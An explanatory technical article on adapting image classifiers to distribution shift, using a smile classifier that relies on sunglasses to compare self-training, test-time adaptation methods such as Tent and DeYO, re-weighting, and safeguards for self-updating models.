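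Gradual self-training also depends on regularisation, meaning anything in training that discourages extreme or overly specific solutions. In the hair example, the old boundary at 0 still separates the two groups after one decade. Because it makes no errors on its own pseudo-labels, training without regularisation doesn't move it towards the middle of the gap between the groups, and by the third decade it misclassifies every man. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the portraits by switching off a normalisation step and dropout, which disables random features during training. Accuracy fell from 82.6% to 76.5%, barely above the 75% of a classifier with no updates. On rotated digits, accuracy remained much lower without regularisation than with it, even with ten times as many images.

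Pseudo-labels also need to be definite. If the classifier trains on its own probabilities, such as "70% woman", its current weights already reproduce them, so there is no error for training to correct. With such soft labels, accuracy on the portraits was 80.1%.

Later work has improved these results moderately. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, train on two neighbouring periods together and shift the weight smoothly from the older to the newer:

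$$(1-\varrho)\,L_{\text{older}} + \varrho\,L_{\text{newer}}, \qquad \varrho \text{ rising from 0 to 1}$$

This is meant to limit the build-up of wrong pseudo-labels from one step to the next. On the portraits, it scored 0.94 points higher than the next best method. In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) learn how the features move from period to period. They report 87.6%, compared with 82.6% for the original gradual method and 83.6% to 84.8% for three others. Methods that try to align the oldest and newest portraits directly reached 71.9% to 73.8%.

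The experiment by Kumar and colleagues that is most relevant to accessories was one of their less successful ones. They mixed in a growing share of digits already rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, instead of rotating all digits a little further at each step, so the collection changed gradually even though each digit changed abruptly. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, no better than self-training directly on the final images.

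Sunglasses spread in the same way. A few more people wear them each year, but each wearer's appearance changes all at once. Gradual self-training therefore suits slow changes in hair length or print quality better than the arrival of a new accessory. A smile classifier that relies on mouths might still label the first people in sunglasses correctly, but the small steps would then add little because sunglasses don't cover the mouth.

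### Updating during use

Test-time adaptation changes the model while it is in use, without separate training periods, using the unlabelled photos it has to classify. Niu and colleagues describe it as the branch of test-time learning that deals with distribution shift. Some methods update the whole network, some update a few added weights, and some change the input photo.

The simplest kind adjusts the normalisation layers, which many networks have between their other layers. Such a layer puts each feature on a common scale by subtracting its mean $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ (this $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the margin above):

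$$\bar x = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x' = \gamma \bar x + \beta$$

The mean and standard deviation normally come from the training photos. Suppose a feature for upturned mouth corners had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training. A clear smile with a value of 14 is then normalized to (14 − 10)/4 = 1. If a dim camera halves all the values, the same smile has a value of 7, and normalizing it with the training statistics gives (7 − 10)/4 = −0.75, which looks like a frown. If the layer instead uses the mean and standard deviation of the new photos, 5 and 2, the result is (7 − 5)/2 = 1 again.

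Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *TENT*, add a second step. After replacing the statistics, their method Tent also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make the predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

which is 0.69 when two classes have equal probability, 0.54 for a prediction of 77% against 23%, and 0 for complete certainty. Each update moves against the slope of the average entropy in a batch, with step size $\eta$:

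$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \gamma}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \beta}$$

These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's weights, so the updates take little compute and leave most of what the network has learned intact. The method minimizes entropy because confident predictions are more often correct. It has to average the entropy over a batch because, for a single photo, the easiest way to lower it is to give all the probability to the class that already has the most.

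In tests on damaged photos, most of the benefit came from the first step. On a set of small photos with heavy noise, blur and similar defects, new statistics alone cut the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and Tent cut it to 14.3%. On a damaged version of ImageNet, the error was 49.9% with new statistics and 44.0% with Tent. When a network trained on photos of house numbers had to read handwritten digits, Tent lowered its error from 18.2% to 10.0%. In the opposite direction, the error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%, because confidence is a poor guide when most predictions are wrong to begin with.

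*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 methods to find which update suits which kind of shift. CLIP is a vision-language model that classifies a photo by comparing its embedding with the embedding of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". An update can therefore also change the text embeddings and leave the image part of the network unchanged. The table gives average accuracy for five representative cases.

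| Method | What it updates | New photos, sketches and artworks of familiar objects | Fine distinctions, such as car models | Noise, blur and other damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| TPS | The embedding of each class's text | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | A running estimate of how common each class is | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| Tent | Normalisation layers | 57.6% | 64.3% | 26.9% |
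| DeYO | Normalisation layers, with a stricter choice of photos | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |

Adjusting normalisation layers suits damaged images because damage alters simple properties such as contrast and fine texture, and these layers control the scale of the features that respond to them. A sketch of a dog changes more than the scale of the features, so moving the description of "dog" works better. For fine distinctions, CLIP's text descriptions are often not specific enough, and the methods that did best collected information over many photos. Tent's gain on damaged images was tiny compared with its earlier results. One likely reason is that this version of CLIP normalises each image separately, so there are no training statistics to replace.

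Huang and colleagues also tested streams in which photos of the same class arrived close together. Most methods stayed near CLIP's original accuracy or fell below it as the clustering became stronger. Here too, the method that worked best was the one that adjusted for what had changed. MOON estimates the mix of classes in each batch, and it reached 71.0% accuracy in the extreme case where the classes arrived one after another.

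The move from the beach to the airport changes which accessory goes with which class, and none of these tests included such a change. Normalisation is unlikely to correct for it. It can rescale the feature for dark lenses, but the lenses still raise the score for "smiling" in the final layer. Lowering the entropy may even make the errors worse, because the sunglasses outweigh the mouth in the smile classifier and the class they indicate is already ahead. Adapting to the airport requires a method that changes the weight of the sunglasses specifically, and if necessary its sign.

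### Re-weighing the sunglasses by estimating the groups

Sun and colleagues re-weigh a cue by treating every combination of class and property as a class of its own. Their classifier for smiles would give each photo four probabilities, one for each group. If $y$ is the class and $s$ indicates sunglasses, the probabilities for a new place are

$$p_{\text{new}}(y,s \mid x) \propto \frac{p_{\text{train}}(y,s \mid x)}{p_{\text{train}}(y,s)}\; p_{\text{new}}(y,s)$$

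The division removes the effect of how common each group was in training, and the multiplication accounts for how common it is now. Adding the results for smiling with sunglasses and smiling without them gives the probability of a smile.

Take the airport guard in sunglasses whose mouth cue correctly indicates "not smiling". Under the training rule he gets a probability of 0.77 for "smiling, with sunglasses" and 0.23 for "not smiling, with sunglasses". These groups made up 47.5% and 2.5% of the training photos. At the airport, where the link is reversed, they make up 2.5% and 47.5%. The two results are

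$$\frac{0.77}{0.475}\times 0.025 \approx 0.04 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.23}{0.025}\times 0.475 \approx 4.4$$

Once they are scaled to add up to 1, the probability of "not smiling" is 99%.

The catch is that nobody has counted the groups at the airport. Sun and colleagues estimate their shares from unlabelled photos with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, usually called EM:

1. Start with the group shares from training.
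2. Use the formula above to calculate each new photo's probabilities under the current shares.
3. Average these probabilities over all the photos, and take the averages as the new shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares stop changing.

For the two-cue smile classifier, the first estimate is that sunglasses match the label for 95% of people. If the true figure at the airport is 5%, the next five estimates are 81%, 53%, 29%, 19% and 14%, and further rounds approach 5%. The estimate falls because the mouth and sunglasses cues keep conflicting, and each round attributes more of the conflict to the sunglasses.

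This only works if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the photos it assigns to a group with 80% probability do belong to that group. Neural networks are often overconfident, so Sun and colleagues use held-out photos to correct the classifier's scores before adapting it. They also train it as if all groups were equally common, because otherwise it might learn too little about mouths for the re-weighting to work.

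On Waterbirds, where bird and background match far less often in the test set than in training, re-weighing raised average accuracy from 93.2% with standard training to 95.2%. On CelebA, where the groups hardly change between training and testing, it made almost no difference. On a collection of online comments, it lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.0%. The gain depends on how much the groups have shifted, and re-weighing can slightly reduce accuracy when the common groups only become more common.

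Labelling a tenth of the training photos for sunglasses may be enough. In a preliminary experiment, Sun and colleagues had a model fill in missing property labels and still got good results with up to 90% of them missing.

### Re-weighing with pseudo-labels from the mouth

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* presents a method that needs no labels for the accessory. It requires training photos from several places where the accessory's link to the class differs, because that is how it separates stable features from unstable ones. For the smile classifier, these would ideally be the mouth and the sunglasses. In a new place, the method then works as follows:

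1. The stable part of the classifier assigns pseudo-labels to the new photos.
2. A second classifier, which sees only the unstable features, learns to predict these pseudo-labels.
3. A correction accounts for the mistakes in the pseudo-labels.
4. The log-odds of the two classifiers are added, as in the two-cue example.

The second classifier's input must exclude the mouth. Otherwise, the classifier could reproduce the pseudo-labels perfectly from the mouth alone and would learn nothing about sunglasses.

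The third step is the important one, and the smile example shows how it works. Suppose the mouth cue is still right for 85% of the people in the new place. Let $q$ be the unknown share of people whose sunglasses match the label, so that they are either smiling with sunglasses or not smiling without. Nobody can observe $q$ without labels. But the developer can count how often the mouth cue and the sunglasses indicate the same class, and this share is $a$. The two agree either when both are right or when both are wrong:

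$$a = 0.85\,q + 0.15\,(1-q)$$

Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{a-0.15}{0.7}$$

The published theorem has the same form, with the accuracy of the pseudo-labels in each class in place of 0.85. (The paper draws each pseudo-label at random according to the predicted probability instead of always taking the likelier class, which changes the constants but not the argument.)

| Agreement between mouth and sunglasses, $a$ | Sunglasses match the label, $q$ | Log-odds of the sunglasses | Best rule |
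|---|---|---|---|
| 81.5% | 95% | +2.94 | Sunglasses mean "smiling" |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | Follow the mouth |
| 18.5% | 5% | −2.94 | Sunglasses mean "not smiling" |

These are the three cases in the original two-cue table, now worked out without any labels from the new place. A classifier that is right 85% of the time can therefore be used to train one that is right 95% of the time. The first classifier's mistakes are equally common among people with and without sunglasses, so they weaken the measured link between sunglasses and smiling by a known amount, which the formula corrects for.

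Without the correction, the developer would take the agreement of 81.5% as the reliability of the sunglasses, which gives log-odds of 1.48. That is less than the mouth's 1.73, so the mouth would decide every answer and accuracy would stay at 85%. Agreement can never exceed 85% in this example, so the sunglasses would not outweigh the mouth in any place.

Experiments support the calculation. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports a test on coloured handwritten digits, where shape gives the right label 75% of the time and colour is a better cue in training but misleading in the test. A classifier trained in the standard way labelled 27.9% of the test images correctly, compared with 70.6% for the stable part alone and 88.1% for the re-weighed classifier. A classifier trained on labelled images from the test setting reached 89.9%. Removing the correction or the calibration made the adapted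 classifier less accurate. The source of the pseudo-labels also matters. In the artificial test where the standard classifier was right 9.9% of the time, training it on its own pseudo-labels did not change its accuracy.

The smile calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The mouth cue is as reliable in the new place as in the old one, and equally reliable for both classes.
- The two cues are still independent given the class.
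- To turn $q$ into a single log-odds value, half the people are smiling and the sunglasses match equally often in both classes.
- There are enough photos to measure $a$.

The last condition is the easiest to satisfy. Sunglasses outweigh the mouth at the airport as long as the agreement is below 25.5%. If the true agreement is 18.5%, about 120 photos are enough to put the whole 95% interval below that limit. With fewer photos, the estimate may be above it, but then the classifier follows the mouth and is still right 85% of the time.

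A change in the mouth cue causes larger errors. Suppose poor lighting at the airport lowers its reliability to 75%, but the developer still assumes 85%. The two cues then agree 27.5% of the time, and the formula gives a match of 18% instead of 5%. The classifier relies on the mouth and is right 75% of the time, instead of the 95% it could reach by using the sunglasses correctly. The developer could roughly check the mouth cue by labelling about a hundred photos from the airport.

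Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy, because a network trained on the smile collection may not have a pure mouth cue. If its "mouth" output copies the sunglasses in 30% of photos, the agreement at the airport rises from 18.5% to 43%. The formula then gives a match of 40%, and the developer concludes that sunglasses hardly matter there. If the assumptions hold, the agreement must lie between 15% and 85%, apart from chance variation, so a value outside this range is a useful warning sign. An agreement of 95%, for example, would mean that sunglasses match the label for an impossible 114% of people. The published algorithm caps such values at 100%, so a developer should check the figure before the cap is applied.

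The developer also has to decide how often to repeat the estimate. If the link between sunglasses and smiling changes with the seasons, a monthly count can track it, provided each month has enough photos. If the match is 95% for six months and 5% for the other six, a count over the whole year would average 50%, so the classifier would ignore the sunglasses all year and be right 85% of the time. It would miss the gain from re-weighing but make no new kind of mistake. Updating in October with the figure from June is riskier, because the classifier would be right only 5% of the time.

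## Keeping updates from strengthening the wrong cue

If pseudo-labels come from the whole classifier and the classifier relies on sunglasses, retraining on those labels can make it rely on sunglasses even more. This problem affects many updates, but the re-weighing method avoids it by taking its pseudo-labels from the mouth alone.

### How a classifier confirms its own mistakes

Suppose the smile classifier is used in a place where sunglasses are unrelated to smiling, so the sunglasses cue matches the label for half the people. The mouth cue is still right 85% of the time, but the classifier gives more weight to the sunglasses, so every pseudo-label follows the sunglasses cue.

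| Cue | Agreement with the true labels | Agreement with the classifier's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 50% | 100% |
| Mouth | 85% | 50% |

The mouth and the sunglasses agree on only half the photos here, so the mouth predicts the pseudo-labels no better than chance, and retraining drops it. At the airport, where the two cues agree only 18.5% of the time, a retrained classifier might even use an upturned mouth as evidence against a smile.

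Accuracy doesn't change at first, because the classifier's answers already followed the sunglasses cue every time. But when the cues conflict, retraining raises the probability it assigns to its answer from 77% to nearly 100%. With a graded mouth cue, accuracy would also drop, because a very broad grin could no longer outweigh the sunglasses.

Discarding the photos with the lowest confidence scores doesn't keep updates from strengthening the wrong cue. The classifier's confidence is 99% when the cues agree, so a strict filter keeps only photos where they agree, and those photos can't be used to tell which cue is better.

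Tent has the same weakness, although it raises confidence instead of assigning labels. Let $m = 1.73$ be the weight of the mouth and $s = 2.94$ the weight of the sunglasses. The entropy is 0.05 on photos where the cues agree and 0.54 where they conflict, so Tent can reduce it most on the conflicting photos. On those photos, the sunglasses outweigh the mouth by $s - m = 1.21$. Widening this gap lowers the entropy, so the update raises $s$ and lowers $m$. (Tent changes the scale of a feature, which has the same effect as changing its weight.) If the mouth had started with the larger weight, the same update would have strengthened the mouth.

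*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general result for classifiers that use a weighted sum of features. The proof assumes that the spurious cue has no link to the label in the new data. If the original classifier is fairly accurate on that data and doesn't rely too much on the cue, minimising entropy drives the cue's weight to zero. Self-training does the same if it relabels the photos after every step.

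If the original classifier ignores the class-defining feature, the update strengthens the spurious cue instead, because a larger weight on that cue moves every score further from the boundary. Even an accurate classifier can strengthen the cue if it is extremely confident about most photos and unsure about a few, because the confident photos then have almost no influence on the update. The proof also doesn't cover the airport, where the link is reversed, but it is still a good reason to correct a classifier's reliance on sunglasses before letting it update itself.

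Updates can also make a classifier give nearly everything the same label. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) shows this with foggy photos from ImageNet. Before the update, a network labelled 25.5% of them "geyser", although only 0.2% showed one. After the update, it gave 99.3% that label. According to the researchers, the shift to foggy photos moves images of other classes across the boundary, and minimising entropy then pulls them closer to the class they have landed in.

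The effect of an update seems to depend on how lopsided the predictions are beforehand. In a test on tissue slides, about half of which showed tumours, a network from one hospital predicted "tumour" for 37% of the slides from a second hospital. The update raised this share to 48%. For a third hospital's slides, the update lowered the share from 15% to zero.

Nielen and colleagues' remedy divides each image's entropy by the share of images that receive the same prediction. With two classes, a predicted tumour at the third hospital would get a weight of 1/(2 × 0.15), or 3.3, and a predicted healthy slide would get 0.6. This prevented the collapse in their tests, but it can't protect the smile classifier. If half the people wear sunglasses, a classifier that relies on the sunglasses will predict "smiling" half the time, so its predictions will look balanced.

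### When the most confident answers are the least accurate

*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) tested what happens when the link between a cue and the class changes. On Waterbirds, where backgrounds match the birds in training but not in testing, the researchers sorted the photos in the worst-performing group by the model's confidence and found that the most confident quarter had the lowest accuracy. Heatmaps of very confident predictions highlighted mainly the bird when the prediction was right and more of the background when it was wrong.

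A method that updates only on confident photos would therefore choose some of the photos the classifier is most likely to get wrong. The researchers accepted photos in order of confidence, starting with the highest, and averaged the error rate over all possible cut-offs. The average for the worst group was 56%. Accepting photos in random order would have given about 35%, the group's overall error rate.

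Their own method, DeYO (short for "Destroy Your Object"), adds a second test:

1. Discard the photos with high entropy.
2. Cut each remaining photo into a grid of four by four patches and shuffle them.
3. Measure how much the probability of the predicted class drops.
4. Update only on photos with a large drop, and give more weight to those with the largest drops and the lowest entropy.

If $\hat y$ is the class predicted for photo $x$ and $x'$ is the shuffled photo, the drop is

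$$D = p_{\hat y}(x) - p_{\hat y}(x')$$

Shuffling a photo's patches breaks up the bird's shape, but patches of water still look like water. Suppose the classifier gives a duck on a lake a probability of 0.98 for "waterbird", and shuffling lowers it by 0.58 to 0.40. The bird's shape must have mattered. If the probability for a sparrow pasted onto a lake falls only from 0.97 to 0.93, the classifier probably relied on the water, and DeYO leaves the photo out of the update. On the Waterbirds dataset, DeYO used a photo only if the drop exceeded 0.5.

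The table compares DeYO with Tent and with EATA and SAR, two methods that skip uncertain photos. In the coloured digits, the colour matches the class in 80% of training images but only 10% of test images.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Coloured digits, average | Coloured digits, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 83.2% | 64.9% | 63.4% | 20.1% |
| Tent | 83.0% | 54.1% | 57.1% | 9.8% |
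| EATA | 82.4% | 52.4% | 60.8% | 18.0% |
| SAR | 82.6% | 53.4% | 58.4% | 12.4% |
| DeYO | 87.4% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 67.4% |

All three confidence-based methods had lower worst-group accuracy than no update. In a separate comparison on Waterbirds, DeYO did even better without its first step, the confidence filter (76.0% against 73.1%), so the filter was doing harm there. When the researchers also used the shuffling test during the original training, leaving out photos with small drops, Tent's worst-group accuracy rose from 52.9% to 58.7%, which fits the advice to correct the classifier first.

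DeYO's success on Waterbirds may not carry over to accessories. The test works there because shuffling breaks up the bird but leaves the background recognisable. Sunglasses have a shape too, so shuffling a portrait breaks up both the glasses and the mouth. The probability of "smiling" may drop sharply whether the classifier uses the glasses or the mouth, and DeYO would then update on photos that strengthen the wrong cue.

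The effect of shuffling on an earring is harder to predict. The earring may fit inside one patch and stay intact, but shuffling also moves it away from the ear. The method seems better suited to dyed hair, since patches of green hair keep their colour when shuffled.

The test can also reject good photos. The researchers acknowledge that a correct prediction based on a small local detail may hold even when the patches are shuffled, and so get a low score. For example, one patch may be enough to tell whether someone's teeth are showing.

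For a smile classifier, it would make more sense to cover the mouth and leave the rest of the face visible. If the classifier still confidently answers "smiling", it must be using something other than the mouth. The Waterbirds experiments give this idea some support. Covering the centre of the photo, where the birds usually are, ranked photos in the worst group slightly better than shuffling did.

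Later work has improved on DeYO mainly for other kinds of shift. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, found that only 60–70% of the photos DeYO selected had correct predictions. Their method, DualTTA, also changes a photo's style, altering properties such as colour and contrast but not layout. It treats a prediction as probably right if shuffling changes it and the new style doesn't, and as probably wrong in the opposite case. The update raises confidence in the first kind of prediction and lowers it in the second.

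On 50,000 noisy photos, 71% of the predictions that DualTTA treated as probably right were right, and 82% of those it treated as probably wrong were wrong. On Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in four styles, DeYO was no better than leaving the network alone (both 59.1%), while DualTTA reached 61.5%. In the worst Waterbirds group, DualTTA led DeYO by only half a point. DualTTA probably wouldn't solve the problem with sunglasses either, because changing the contrast leaves them in place and shuffling breaks up the mouth along with the sunglasses.

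In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO five times on the same kind of blurred photos, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was nearly identical, from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, so choosing the most confident version would have been a mistake. The researchers instead update several copies of the network, push them to differ, and combine their predictions. This raised accuracy by one to four percentage points in their tests. The result depends less on luck, but copies that all start out relying on sunglasses could still agree on the wrong answer.

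### When updating helps, harms or does nothing

Despite these failures, updating can improve accuracy. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three methods on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photos with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. Tent raised average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, EATA by 12.3, and replacing the normalisation statistics alone by 12.2. The uncertainty is too large to rank the three, but all clearly beat the original network. In the hardest case, severe impulse noise, Tent raised accuracy from 27% to 67%.

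Tent lowered accuracy in 6 of the 75 conditions, and each of the other methods lowered it in 7. These losses occurred with mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the original network was already right at least 90% of the time. They were also small; with slightly altered brightness, for example, Tent lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. A developer who knows that the new photos look much like the old ones should probably not update the classifier.

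EATA did very little updating, apparently because its filters let so few photos through. Its results differed from those of new statistics alone by an average of 0.09 points. A developer could mistake this inactivity for proof that the filters make updating safe.

Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran the methods on 256 consecutive batches without resetting the network, and none of them collapsed. Tent did two points better on noisy photos the second time they appeared. These results are reassuring for damaged images, but the test never changed which cue went with which class. On Waterbirds, Tent barely changed the average, but the worst group lost more than 10 points.

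Updating also takes time, which most comparisons leave out. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, tested nine methods under 16 kinds of time limit on ImageNet photos with 15 kinds of damage. The method that usually ranked first without a time limit did not rank first in 211 of the 240 combinations of time limit and damage.

In the strictest test of this kind, a new batch arrived every 40 milliseconds, about as long as the network needed to classify a batch. Tent took 97 milliseconds per batch, so it missed more than half the batches. Missed batches count as wrong in the last column.

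| Method | Batches classified | Accuracy on those batches | Accuracy over all batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| New statistics only | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| DeYO | 31.8% | 45.0% | 14.3% |

When the methods had four times as long between batches, their ranking was almost the same as without a time limit. A program that sorts holiday photos overnight can therefore use a slow method. For a camera at an airport gate, updating only the statistics may be better, although this won't correct the weight the classifier gives to sunglasses.

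Stopping adaptation partway can leave a classifier less accurate than not adapting it at all. In another test, Sreeram and colleagues allowed each method one second of extra computing and then froze the network. Of the six methods that adjust weights, five fell to 0.1% accuracy on the remaining photos, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, because their normalisation statistics had not had time to settle. The sixth, which kept the statistics from training, stayed at 32.2%.

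### Safeguards for a classifier that updates itself

The simplest safeguard is to keep an unchanged copy of the original classifier. The developer can then run both versions on the same photos and compare their predictions. If the predictions differ on 40 of 1,000 photos, a person only has to label those 40 to find out which version is more accurate on the whole set.

The original can also hold the update back. Shamsi and colleagues use a penalty for moving away from the original weights $\theta_0$ in one version of their method. In simplified form, each copy minimises

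$$H(\theta) + \frac{c}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the predictions and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. EATA has a similar penalty. Neither helps if the original already follows sunglasses, because the penalty then preserves the mistake. The reference should be a classifier that has passed the tests on matched pairs, if necessary after the developer has retrained its final layer.

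Two versions that both rely on sunglasses will make mostly the same errors, so comparing them isn't enough. The developer also needs a small set of labelled photos from the new place that includes all four groups. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds test, Tent raised average accuracy from 81.8% to 83.6% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 55.0%. A developer who checked only the average would have accepted that update.

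About a hundred photos per group should reveal a loss of that size. Because both versions classify the same photos, only the changed answers matter. If an update makes 15 right answers in a group wrong and 4 wrong answers right, a split that uneven is unlikely to be due to chance, as with the flips in matched pairs. The check photos must stay out of the update, and the developer should replace some of them regularly so that they include current styles of sunglasses.

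Restricting what an update may change also helps, but the number of weights it changes is a poor guide to its safety. The network that labelled nearly every foggy photo a geyser had changed only its normalisation layers. For the smile classifier, a better restriction would be to freeze the part that detects mouths and adjust only the weight given to sunglasses, as re-weighing does. The developer can also limit how much that weight changes in one update.

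Restrictions can be so tight that the updates have no effect, as with EATA on CIFAR-10-C. Developers can check for this by recording how many photos pass the filters and how many answers change.

Some updates will go wrong anyway, so the developer needs a way to undo them. Guha Majumdar and Saha describe two existing methods that do this. SAR restores the model when its loss collapses, and CoTTA resets a random selection of weights to their original values at every step. A drop in accuracy on any group in the check set is a better automatic trigger than one based on confidence. A confidence trigger would miss the smile classifier's problem, because that classifier becomes more confident as it gets worse.

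The saved version has to include the normalisation statistics as well as the weights. Switching off further updates is no substitute for restoring that version, as the frozen networks in *Tempora* show. The developer should also keep the original, not just the latest few versions. If each monthly update lowers accuracy in the worst group by one point, no single month looks alarming, but after a year the loss is 12 points.

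### Confirmation from outside: Face ID

The safeguards so far mostly catch bad updates after they happen. Outside confirmation can prevent them because it doesn't depend on the classifier's own answer. The passcode is a convenient source of such confirmation for Face ID, which unlocks Apple's phones and tablets.

Face ID matches identities, so it answers a different question from the smile classifier. The device stores mathematical representations of the owner's face and compares each new capture with them. Apple's *Facial matching security* describes two ways in which the stored data can change:

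- After a successful match, Face ID may keep the new representation if its quality is good enough. It uses this for a limited number of further matches and then deletes it.
- After a failed match that was still fairly close, the user may enter the passcode straight away. Face ID then captures the face again and adds the new representation to the stored ones. It deletes the addition if the user stops matching it, or after a limited number of matches.

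According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, Face ID adapts automatically to make-up or a growing beard. If a man shaves off a full beard, however, it confirms his identity with the passcode before updating his face data.

The passcode is good evidence because a mistake by the face matcher doesn't make anyone more likely to know it. It isn't enough alone, since owners sometimes tell their passcode to a friend whose face shouldn't be added. Requiring a near match is meant to exclude most such people. A sister who looks very similar and knows the passcode might still get through, but the time limit means the device eventually deletes a wrong addition even if nobody notices it.

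The first route has no outside confirmation, so it is closer to self-training. If Face ID wrongly accepts a stranger, it could keep that stranger's representation for a while. Apple's limits on quality and number of uses should reduce the damage, but Apple gives no measured accuracy for either kind of update. Its figure of less than one in a million is the chance that a random person could unlock a device with a single enrolled appearance, not the rate at which updates add the wrong face.

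For a smile classifier, the nearest equivalent to a passcode is a correction from someone who has seen the photo. A photo app could update its classifier only after users change a wrong "smiling" tag, and let the update expire unless later corrections support it. A missing correction is weak evidence that a tag is right, because many users never look at the tags. The app would also have to ask about some uncorrected photos, including enough of unsmiling people in sunglasses to show whether the classifier treats sunglasses as a sign of smiling.
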